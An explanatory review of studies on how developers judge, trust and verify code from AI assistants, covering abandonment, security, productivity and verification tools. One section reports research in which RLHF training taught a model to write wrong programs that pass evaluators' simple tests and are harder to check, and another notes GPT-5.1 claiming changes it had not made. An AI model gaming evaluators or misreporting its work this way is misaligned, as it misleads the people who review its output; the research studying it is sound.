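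When an answer didn't work, participants most often broke the task into smaller parts (32 times). They rephrased the prompt without adding information 25 times, but this rarely fixed a deeper error in the model's reasoning. They repaired the code themselves 21 times, told ChatGPT what was wrong with it 21 times, and added code or other details to the prompt 16 times.

According to the paper, 17 of the 26 participants abandoned ChatGPT. The researchers based this count mainly on asking participants in interviews whether they had wanted to give up on it at any point, and checked the answers against recordings and chat logs. Some participants may have wanted to give up but kept using it, so the number who abandoned it may be lower.

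Some developers clearly stopped asking. After two exchanges, one professional said they didn't trust ChatGPT to fix "the minor things", sent no more prompts and finished by hand. Another gave up after four failed attempts and found a useful tutorial online, but one student carried on through ten failures and blamed themselves.

The researchers used a statistical model to compare abandonment after different kinds of response. The odds of abandonment were 11 times as high after an unhelpful response as after a helpful one (an odds ratio of 11). Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that the probability was 11 times as high. The table shows what the ratio would mean if the probability of abandonment were 20% after a helpful response.

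| Response | Odds ratio | Odds of abandonment | Probability of abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Partially helpful | About 3 | 0.79 | 44% |
| Unhelpful | About 11 | 2.75 | 73% |

The probability is less than four times as high with an unhelpful response as with a helpful one. The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 4 to 32 based on the reported standard error.

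Each additional prompt was associated with 16% lower odds of abandonment, based on the coefficient of −0.175, although the text reports 17%. Five additional prompts would correspond to 58% lower odds, which in the example would reduce the probability of abandonment after an unhelpful response from 73% to 53%.

These links don't prove that unhelpful responses made people give up, or that prompting kept them going. The researchers asked about giving up once per participant but applied the answer to every part of the task, producing 302 observations from 26 people. Someone who lost patience with the form would be counted as abandoning ChatGPT on the profile picture too, even if that part went perfectly. The statistical model also doesn't show whether an unhelpful response came before or after the participant wanted to stop.

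Another problem is that helpfulness was measured by what participants did with the code. A response counted as helpful if the participant kept the code, and as unhelpful if they removed all of it or started again. A participant who was already fed up might have thrown away code that a more patient one would have repaired. Difficult work could also make responses worse and make people more likely to give up.

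The link between sending further prompts and continuing to use ChatGPT is partly automatic, because people who stop using it send no more prompts, while those who stay have time to send many, whether or not the prompts help. So the link doesn't mean that an assistant could retain frustrated users by getting them to ask again.

Wanting to give up on ChatGPT had no detectable relationship with the finished page's score.

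### Did a newer model help?

Tie and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1 and six other professional developers. The first response was often better than before, and participants could get a close copy of the page from a screenshot with little effort. Problems began when they asked for changes. One participant said, "The more I try to fix this, the worse it gets". The model sometimes rewrote code they wanted to keep, brought back old mistakes, or reported a change when the code was the same.

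All nine types of failure from the original experiment occurred again. The researchers recorded 15 cases in which GPT-5.1 kept giving the same answer despite a changed prompt, or 37.5% of the total by their count. The figure for the older models was 9%, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was worse, because the participants were different, the groups were small, and people who get a nearly finished page straight away may spend more of their time on awkward details.

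The replication was also qualitative, so it provides no new estimate of the odds ratio. It suggests that a better first attempt doesn't guarantee better later ones. Failed answers may have made later ones worse by remaining in the conversation. If so, a new chat with a complete prompt might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test this.

### When is another attempt worth it?

Several of the participants who gave up said further prompting wasn't worth the effort. One felt they were "wasting time on something that doesn't work".

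Suppose it takes six minutes to fix a bad suggestion by hand, and one minute to request another attempt, wait for it and check it. If the new attempt works with probability *p*, and the developer fixes the code by hand when it doesn't, the expected time is

$$1 + 6(1 - p)$$

This is less than six minutes when *p* is above 1/6, or about 17%. In general, another attempt saves time on average if its chance of success is greater than the time it takes divided by the time the fix would take.

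The same reasoning can justify resending an identical prompt. If a careful rewrite takes three extra minutes and doing the task by hand takes six, the rewrite has to raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points (3 ÷ 6) to be worth it. If the task would take an hour by hand, the rewrite only has to raise the chance by five points. Google's developers were mostly requesting small edits, so their reluctance to rewrite prompts may often have been sensible.

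Repeated failures should make a developer less willing to retry, because they suggest that the model can't solve the task with the same prompt. In an example from the previous section, the model always fails on 20% of tasks, and each attempt at the rest has a 62.5% chance of success. Out of 100 tasks, the first attempt fails on 50. The model can never solve 20 of these with the same prompt, and it was unlucky on the other 30. A second attempt solves 62.5% of those 30, or about 19, so its chance of success is 37.5%, down from 50% on the first.

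The table continues the calculation. The last column shows the results if the developer accepts every correct attempt, but also accepts one in five wrong attempts without noticing the mistake.

| Attempt | Chance that it is correct | Share of accepted code that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 17% |
| Second, after one failure | 37.5% | 25% |
| Third, after two failures | 22.5% | 41% |
| Fourth, after three failures | 11% | 62% |

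If the developer never accepted wrong code, the second and third attempts would be worth a minute each, since their chances of success are above 17%, but the fourth would not. If the developer fails to notice one wrong attempt in five, however, code accepted on the fourth attempt is more likely to be wrong than right.

Accepting wrong code also costs time. Suppose a missed mistake takes 30 minutes to find and fix later, and the developer misses a fraction *m* of wrong attempts. The expected time for one more attempt becomes

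$$1 + (1 - p)\,[6(1 - m) + 30m]$$

For the second attempt, *p* is 37.5% and *m* is 20%, so the expected time is 7.75 minutes, compared with six minutes to fix the first attempt by hand. The next table shows how high the chance of success must be for another attempt to save time.

| Wrong attempts that the developer misses | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 1 in 20 | 31% |
| 1 in 5 | 54% |
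| 39% | 67% |

The 39% comes from Kabir and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT and Stack Overflow, where participants missed that share of the incorrect answers. A developer working on familiar code may miss far fewer. If they missed one in 20, the second attempt in the example would be worthwhile but the third would not.

The calculation assumes that the developer's own fix always works. If they might introduce a bug that takes 30 minutes to fix later, another attempt would be worthwhile at a lower chance of success.

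## Does perceived helpfulness track correctness?

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 70 of them correct, and two developers each accept 75. The first developer reads the code and accepts 60 correct suggestions and 15 wrong ones. The second chooses at random and accepts, on average, 52.5 correct suggestions and 22.5 wrong ones.

| | First developer accepts | First developer rejects | Second developer accepts | Second developer rejects |
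|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions (70) | 60 | 10 | 52.5 | 17.5 |
| Wrong suggestions (30) | 15 | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

The two developers have identical acceptance rates, but 80% of the code the first accepts is correct, compared with 70% for the second, which is the same share the second would get by accepting everything. The second developer is an extreme but plausible case, since Jiang and colleagues could predict most decisions without knowing anything about the suggestion itself.

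To see how well a developer judges code, we need to compare how often they accept correct suggestions with how often they accept wrong ones. One developer accepts 86% of correct suggestions and 50% of wrong ones, a gap of 36 percentage points. Another accepts 75% of both, so the gap is zero.

Now suppose a better model gets 95 out of 100 suggestions right, and the first developer judges code exactly as well as before.

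| First developer's results | 70 of 100 correct | 95 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted | 60 | 81.4 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 15 | 2.5 |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 10 | 13.6 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 15 | 2.5 |
| Share of accepted code that is correct | 80% | 97% |
| Share of rejected code that is wrong | 60% | 16% |

The developer accepts far fewer bugs, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the model, because accepting every suggestion would now give code that is 95% correct. Most of the suggestions the developer rejected would have worked.

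Developers' judgement is also harder to study when errors are rare. With the better model, the first developer accepts 2.5 wrong suggestions in 100, and a developer who accepts 75% of suggestions at random accepts 3.75, so researchers would need a lot of data to tell them apart. The correlation between acceptance and correctness falls from 0.38 to 0.21, although the first developer's judgement hasn't changed. A low correlation can therefore mean that developers judge badly or that there were few errors to find.

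The example assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to spot as the old ones. If better models mostly stop making the obvious mistakes, developers will miss a larger share of those that are left.

### Most correct code is valued, but so is a lot of wrong code

The study by Dibia and colleagues has real numbers for a table like the first one. Programmers rated 290 generated solutions to short Python problems, and the researchers ran each solution's tests. A solution counts as useful here if its average rating was at least 3 out of 5 ("somewhat useful").

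| | Rated useful | Rated less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Passed its tests (77) | 75 | 2 |
| Failed its tests (213) | 90 | 123 |

The programmers found 97% of the passing code useful, compared with 42% of the failing code, so their ratings tracked correctness. On the full rating scale, the correlation between passing and perceived value was 0.62. But 90 of the 165 solutions they found useful had failed, so a good rating was weak evidence that the code was correct.

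This is partly because the models were weak by today's standards, and partly because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that failed their tests but resembled the correct answer, or passed without resembling it. A more accurate assistant can make perceived helpfulness a much better guide to correctness, even if programmers get no better at judging code. If they reacted in the same way to an assistant that was right 95% of the time, about 98% of the code they found useful would be correct.

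To reflect the work that failing code can save, Dibia and colleagues propose a score that gives it partial credit:

$$\text{score} = \min(1,\ \text{passed} + \text{similarity})$$

Here "passed" is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, and "similarity" runs from 0 to 1, with higher values when fewer characters need to change to match the reference solution. A failing solution with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.8, and every passing solution scores 1. Combining the two measures raised the correlation with perceived value to 0.70. The score seems reasonable for choosing a model that developers will find useful, provided they notice which code needs repair.

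Developers may not always notice when AI-generated code is incorrect. Even when programmers had a correct solution and the tests on screen, their accuracy ratings had a correlation of only 0.66 with the test results.

### Correct answers that students rated poorly

People can also be dissatisfied with correct answers. *CodeAid* (Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for a university C programming course with about 700 students. The assistant explained concepts and errors but was designed to avoid giving students finished code. When students asked for help writing a program, it usually gave them pseudo-code, an outline of the steps in nearly plain English.

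Students had to rate the usefulness of each response from 1 to 5 before they could ask another question. Separately, two researchers checked a random sample of about 1,750 responses and marked a response incorrect if it had even a minor inaccuracy.

| Feature | Correct responses | Students' mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explain Code | 95% | 4.17 |
| Help Write Code | 92% | 3.29 |
| General Question | 91% | 4.04 |
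| Question from Code | 66% | 3.28 |
| Help Fix Code | 63% | 2.67 |

Among four of the five features, students rated the more accurate ones higher, as expected. The exception, Help Write Code, was as accurate as General Question, but students rated it 0.75 points lower, about the same as a feature that was wrong a third of the time. The most likely explanation is that students who asked for help writing code wanted code. Those who gave low ratings complained of incomplete or irrelevant answers.

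Halfway through the course, the researchers switched to a newer model and redesigned several features. The share of correct responses rose from 74% to 87%, but students' ratings hardly changed for most features and fell from 2.88 to 2.38 for Help Fix Code. Some students said that feature worked poorly on the longer programs they were writing by then.

About half of the improvement in correctness probably came from a change in what students asked. General questions, which CodeAid usually got right, rose from 34% of requests to 52%. If each feature's accuracy had stayed at its average for the whole course, that shift would have raised overall correctness from about 76% to 82%. This makes the flat ratings less surprising, because each feature may have improved less than overall correctness did.

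These are averages for whole features, so they don't show whether students rated correct answers higher than wrong ones from the same feature. That comparison would test their judgement more directly.

### Do developers prefer the models that help them most?

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared programmers' opinions of an assistant with how well they worked when using it. They built a browser-based code editor and recruited 243 people, 80% of them students. One group worked without AI. Three groups got inline completions, each from a different model (CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b or GPT-3.5). Another three could each chat with a version of one of those models, and a fourth could chat with GPT-4o. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which they added later.

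Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could from a pool of 17. They couldn't search the web or paste in text from elsewhere. As in real use, the assistant received the task description only if the participant typed it in. A task counted as complete only when the code passed hidden tests, so completion time measured how long participants took to produce working code.

The table combines the completion and chat groups for each model, except in the columns on acceptance and copying. Participants without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

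| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Completions accepted | Chat messages with code copied | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 seconds shorter | – | – | 6.9 |

The time saving was statistically significant only with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.04), not with GPT-4o (p = 0.10) or CodeLlama-34b (p = 0.12). No model detectably changed the number of tasks people completed, which averaged 3.6. Mozannar and colleagues think 35 minutes may have been too short for a difference to appear.

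The three older models ranked in the same order on acceptance, copying and helpfulness ratings, but in a different order on working speed. CodeLlama-34b ranked last on the first three measures, yet participants who chatted with it finished tasks 22.8% faster than those who chatted with the smaller CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%).

Developers' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. In the completion group, 54% of the responses about it were complaints that it lacked context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of its suggestions had nothing to do with the earlier code or were in the wrong programming language. In chat, it took about 10 seconds to answer, twice as long as the other two models. Irrelevant suggestions are annoying but quick to dismiss, so they may hurt a model's reputation more than they slow developers down.

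The paper compares too few models to support its summary's claim that programmers' preferences "do not correlate with their actual performance". GPT-3.5 ranked first among the three older models for both preference and speed, and only the other two swapped places. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models also wasn't significant (p = 0.19). A safer reading is that people's preferences didn't reflect a real difference in how much two models helped them.

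Participants rated chat as much more helpful than completions (p < 0.001), although they performed about equally well with either. They may have liked being able to ask questions and get explanations, though some complained that chat answers were too long.

In this study, retention matched how fast people worked with each model better than acceptance did. Accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 were more likely than those from CodeLlama-7b to remain unchanged in the code for the next minute. Ziegler and colleagues had found no link between retention and how productive developers felt, so retention may be a better measure of how much a model helps than of how much people like it. This is only a possibility, since the comparison covers just three models.

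Scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, also predicted speed better than people's preferences did, but speed didn't increase in proportion to the scores.

| Comparison of chat models | Difference in benchmark score | Difference in participants' speed |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34b against CodeLlama-7b | 19% better | 22.8% faster |
| GPT-3.5 against CodeLlama-34b | 85% better | 8.3% faster (−11.2% to 24.6%) |

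The second difference in speed could easily be zero, and GPT-4o wasn't significantly faster than GPT-3.5. Once a model can write most of the code for a short task, developers presumably spend much of the remaining time describing the task and checking the result.

The benefit also depended on the task. With AI, participants took 26.3% less time to rearrange data and 17.1% less to edit existing code, but 11.4% more to solve algorithm problems. The algorithm problems came from the HumanEval benchmark, so people got the least help with the kind of problem it contains.

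### Insecure code that passes ordinary tests

Code can do its job and still be unsafe. Here are two invented ways of adding a student to a database in JavaScript.

```javascript
// Joins the name to the command
db.run("INSERT INTO students VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");

// Sends the name separately
db.run("INSERT INTO students VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age]);
```

Both versions work for a student called Ana. The first fails for a student called O'Brien, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name. The same weakness allows SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a "name" that contains database commands. A developer who tests the code only with simple names won't see any difference between them.

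Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, security-related tasks, including one like this. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them an assistant based on Codex, while the other 14 worked without AI. Both groups could use the web and had up to two hours. The table gives the share of answers in each group that were secure, whether or not they fully worked.

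| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, 36% of the AI group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others (p = 0.041). The assistant often joined the user's text directly to the command, as in the first version above.

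Some participants tested whether their code worked but not whether it was secure. One received insecure code for signing messages, added a missing import, wrote tests to check that it worked, and submitted it when the tests passed. Another put off testing, saying while working, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

On every task, participants with AI also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without AI did. Among those who gave insecure answers on the encryption task, participants with AI rated their answers' security at 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those without it. The assistant seems to have made people more confident in their code's security on tasks where it was making the code less secure.

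Within the AI group, people who wrote insecure answers also trusted the assistant more. Their average trust was 4.0 on the file task and 3.53 on the signing task, compared with 1.5 and 1.0 among those who wrote secure answers. But only about four people wrote a secure answer to the file task, and just one to the signing task, so these comparisons are weak evidence.

The evidence that AI made the code less secure is also weaker than the paper's summary implies. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience and security training, the overall effect of having AI narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The effect wasn't significant on any individual task after they corrected for multiple tests. Its direction was the same on four of the five tasks, but its size is very uncertain because only 14 people worked without AI.

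On the database task, people with a background in security copied 7% of the assistant's outputs directly into their code, while people without that background copied 25%. Across all the tasks, 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written. People with a security background were probably better at deciding what to keep, although some may have written more of the code themselves.

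Codex is now several generations old, so these percentages aren't a reliable estimate of how much insecure code current assistants write. The testing problem depends less on the model, because a developer who never tries an unusual input won't discover how the code handles it.

### Training a model to win approval

If people approve some wrong code, a model trained to win their approval could learn to produce more of it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, developers usually collect human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the first model to raise its predicted scores.

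Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgements of code to base a model's reward on, so they used an automatic substitute. In a trial run, their evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

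They trained a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, in this way on difficult programming problems. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had up to ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
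| Wrong programs that evaluators judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, but the programs were hardly any more likely to be correct. The evaluators' error rate rose to almost 50%, the rate expected from guessing. They spent slightly longer on the newer programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra errors weren't due to less effort.

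The evaluators' comments and the programs suggest that the training misled evaluators by producing incorrect programs that could pass their tests. Incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

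The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Developers say they value good structure, but evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the model had effectively learned to pass. The model also made fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. Code can therefore win approval by being hard to check as well as by looking neat.

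When the same training method rewarded true correctness instead, the model wrote more correct programs and its incorrect ones misled people far less often, so the method itself wasn't the problem.

This experiment is relevant to products like Cursor's Tab model, which is trained with a reward for suggestions that developers accept, but the evidence is indirect. The experiment's reward came from tests chosen to imitate human approval. The model was also small, the problems resembled those in programming contests, and with ten evaluators the increase in errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

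### When preferences do follow correctness

Running the code may bring people's preferences closer to correctness, since BigCodeArena's ranking of models agreed better with test results than Copilot Arena's. SWE-IF also found that correctness helped predict the ratings that models received from human votes.

These results are compatible with the experiment by Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators could also run the code. Running code helps people find a mistake when they try something that makes it visible. A few clicks are enough to show that a game doesn't start, but a few simple inputs may not show that an algorithm fails on large numbers. Kabir and colleagues' participants could also run code, and they still missed many of ChatGPT's incorrect answers.

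Voters can also rank models correctly while often misjudging individual programs. Suppose one model is correct 90% of the time and another 60%, and voters often can't tell which of two programs works. The better model may still win most votes over thousands of comparisons and so rank higher. But a developer who relies on the same judgement to decide whether to accept a single program could be wrong quite often.

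### Feeling faster

A developer can accept only correct code and still misjudge how much time the assistant saved. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* measured both how much time developers felt they saved and how long their tasks took. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

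| | Effect of allowing AI on time taken | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. But the developers' estimate is far outside that range, and it barely changed after many hours of using the tools.

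The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. But no one did the same task both ways, so they could only guess how long an AI-assisted task would have taken without AI.

The recordings suggest where some of the time went. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be one reason it felt faster. The extra time doesn't seem to have improved the code, because the researchers saw similar quality with and without AI.

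The result applies to developers who knew their projects extremely well. The projects were large and had high standards that the AI often had no information about. The researchers thought AI might speed up work on smaller or less familiar projects, and that later models might do so even on the projects studied.

In February, METR (2026), which ran that trial, reported on a second one. It began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. This time, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

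METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that the true gain was larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Other developers found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

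So the second trial was least able to measure the tasks on which developers thought AI helped most. They may have been right about those tasks, but the first trial is a reason not to rely on their judgment alone. As developers become more attached to AI, fewer of them will agree to the comparison that could show whether they are right.

Surveys avoid that problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they measure only what people believe. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

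Estimates of how much AI increases speed and how much it increases value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten. The work is ten times faster, but the gain in value is small if the dashboard isn't important and they would never have spent ten hours on it.

METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public results of the AI-assisted work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or they may have given it too much weight.

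## What helps developers judge code better before they accept it?

In the previous section's example, a developer accepted 60 of 70 correct suggestions and 15 of 30 wrong ones. A useful aid would help them accept more correct suggestions and fewer wrong ones. Suppose they try three aids.

| Aid | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Share of accepted code that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
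| None | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| A persuasive explanation | 66 | 22 | 75% |
| A general warning to be careful | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| A check that exposes faults | 63 | 6 | 91% |

The warning keeps out three bugs and 12 pieces of working code, and the code that gets through is no more reliable than before.

Explanations often seem to have the same effect as the one in the table. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, comments led programmers to use more of an AI solution. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments with other decision aids in which explanations could increase people's reliance on AI whether or not it was right. According to research cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explanations help only if they make the answer easier to check.

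Developers could be much better at judging AI-generated code. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers approved 74% of correct AI-written assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

### Confirming tests before seeing the code

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe TiCoder, a tool that asks developers what the code should do before showing them any. A language model writes several candidate functions and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, then asks the developer about the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If *a* candidates pass a test and *b* fail it, the test's score is

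$$\frac{\min(a, b)}{\max(a, b)}$$

With ten candidates, a test that five of them pass scores 1, and a test that nine pass scores 0.11. The first test is more useful because it removes half of the candidates whichever way the developer answers.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. The request leaves unclear whether an element that appears twice in both lists should appear twice in the result. TiCoder shows the developer a test that expects the element twice, and if the developer rejects the test, TiCoder discards every candidate solution that keeps duplicates.

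Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers, nine of them from universities. Each task came with five code candidates, one of them correct, and participants had to say which, if any, was correct. Everyone did one task without tests, one in which they marked two tests as right or wrong, and one in which they supplied the expected results.

| | No tests | Marking tests | Supplying results |
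|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental workload (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Marking tests significantly improved participants' judgements (p = 0.001). Supplying results improved them less, and that gain wasn't significant. The differences in time weren't significant either, but both kinds of test significantly reduced the workload.

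Part of the gain came from having less code to judge. Participants who answered the tests correctly had three or four candidates left instead of five, which would raise the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That increase is too small to explain the rise from 40% to 84%, although fewer candidates also leave more time for each one.

The researchers picked tests that each exposed one or two wrong candidates, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with weak tests. If all the candidates are based on the same misreading of the request, no test will distinguish between them, and TiCoder will have no useful question to show the developer.

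Developers can also get the tests wrong. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. When TiCoder proposed that the answer for `[1, 2, 4, 6]` was 0, everyone correctly agreed. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half of them said 3. A wrong answer like this makes TiCoder discard all the correct code. Fakhoury and colleagues doubt that everyone would have rejected 3 if TiCoder had proposed it, and their concern seems justified, given the programmers who approved half of the incorrect assertions.

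In a larger test, a simulated user answered the questions, always correctly. On one benchmark, one answer raised the share of problems on which GPT-4's top-ranked candidate was correct from 67% to 82%. The paper's summary gives an average gain of 46 percentage points after five answers, but the figures in its results table average about 33 points. Real developers would gain less because they sometimes answer wrongly.

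### Showing values while the code runs

Live programming shows each variable's value beside the code and updates it as the developer edits. Without it, a developer who wants to see what happens halfway through a function usually has to add print statements, run the code and match the output to the right lines.

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight people who used an editor with live values to nine who used the same editor with an ordinary "Run" button. Both groups had ten minutes and five AI suggestions per task.

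One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie, and none of the suggestions was correct. The other task was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs that had some values missing, and two of the suggestions were correct.

| Failure | Live values (8 people) | Run button (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted wrong code for the letter pairs without noticing | 0 | 3 |
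| Ran out of time before they had judged the suggestions for the dog data | 0 | 3 |

Three people in the "Run" group accepted wrong code, and three failed to settle on correct code that was in front of them. Live values may therefore have helped people tell correct code from wrong code instead of just making them stricter. But the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant on either task (p = 0.206). Across both tasks, five of the nine people with the "Run" button failed at least once, compared with none of the eight with live values. That difference has a p-value of about 0.03, but the researchers didn't plan this comparison, so it is only weak evidence that live values helped.

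Live values seem to have helped because the string contained two letter pairs with the same count, and this tie was hard to see from the final answer. Five of the eight people with live values noticed the tie in the intermediate results. Three people in the other group missed it. One of them never ran the code, and another relied on an incorrect comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically.

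A live display shows values only for the input the developer gives it. If the string had contained no tie, every value on the screen would have looked right. Ferdowsi and colleagues also used small, self-contained problems, and a long program would produce more values than anyone could read.

### Highlighting code that may need editing

An editor could highlight the tokens that the model gave the lowest probabilities. But a low probability may only mean there were several good options. If a model could equally well call a variable `total`, `result` or `answer`, each name gets a probability of about a third, and all three would work. The model can also give a mistake a high probability.

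Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this kind of highlighting with another that marked the tokens programmers were most likely to edit. To find those tokens, they asked six people to repair each piece of code and highlighted the tokens that at least four of them changed.

Thirty other programmers then repaired three flawed completions, each with different highlighting. They had up to ten minutes for each.

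| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = 0.145).

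Programmers would have changed many of the highlighted tokens anyway. Without highlights, they left 54% of the tokens in the last column unchanged, so highlighting those tokens reduced the unchanged share by about 18 percentage points. Highlighting low-probability tokens reduced it by only three points. One participant said there were so many of these highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

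All three completions contained errors, so the experiment can't show whether highlights would lead people to change code that was already correct. The edit-based highlights also had an unrealistic advantage, because they came from people repairing the same code. A real product would have to predict edits to code nobody had seen before.

Even these highlights could miss a fault. In a task to convert a number to base 7, the only highlight was on an unwanted zero. Deleting the zero made the code pass the tests, but it still failed in an edge case. Three of the nine people with this highlight submitted code with that fault, as did five of the 21 in the other conditions. The three submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for those without highlights and 9.1 for those with low-probability ones. Perhaps they took the lack of other highlights as a sign that the rest was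 fine, but there are too few cases to tell.

### Critiques from a second model

A critique can explain what is wrong with the code as well as where to look. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and described each bug, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind the contractors preferred.

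CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

Contractors also wrote more complete reviews, finding more real faults, when they started from CriticGPT's draft than when they worked without AI. These reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented problems because contractors deleted some of its comments. They still contained more invented problems than reviews written without AI.

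McAleese and colleagues could make the critiques longer or shorter. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, and the researchers didn't know which length would be best.

False alarms matter more as assistants improve. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong suggestions and 20% of correct ones.

| Wrong suggestions out of 100 | Wrong ones it objects to | Correct ones it objects to | Objections that are false alarms |
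|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 14 | 37% |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 83% |

A developer who gets used to false alarms may start ignoring correct warnings. The main evaluation of CriticGPT can't show whether this happens, because it used code known to contain bugs.

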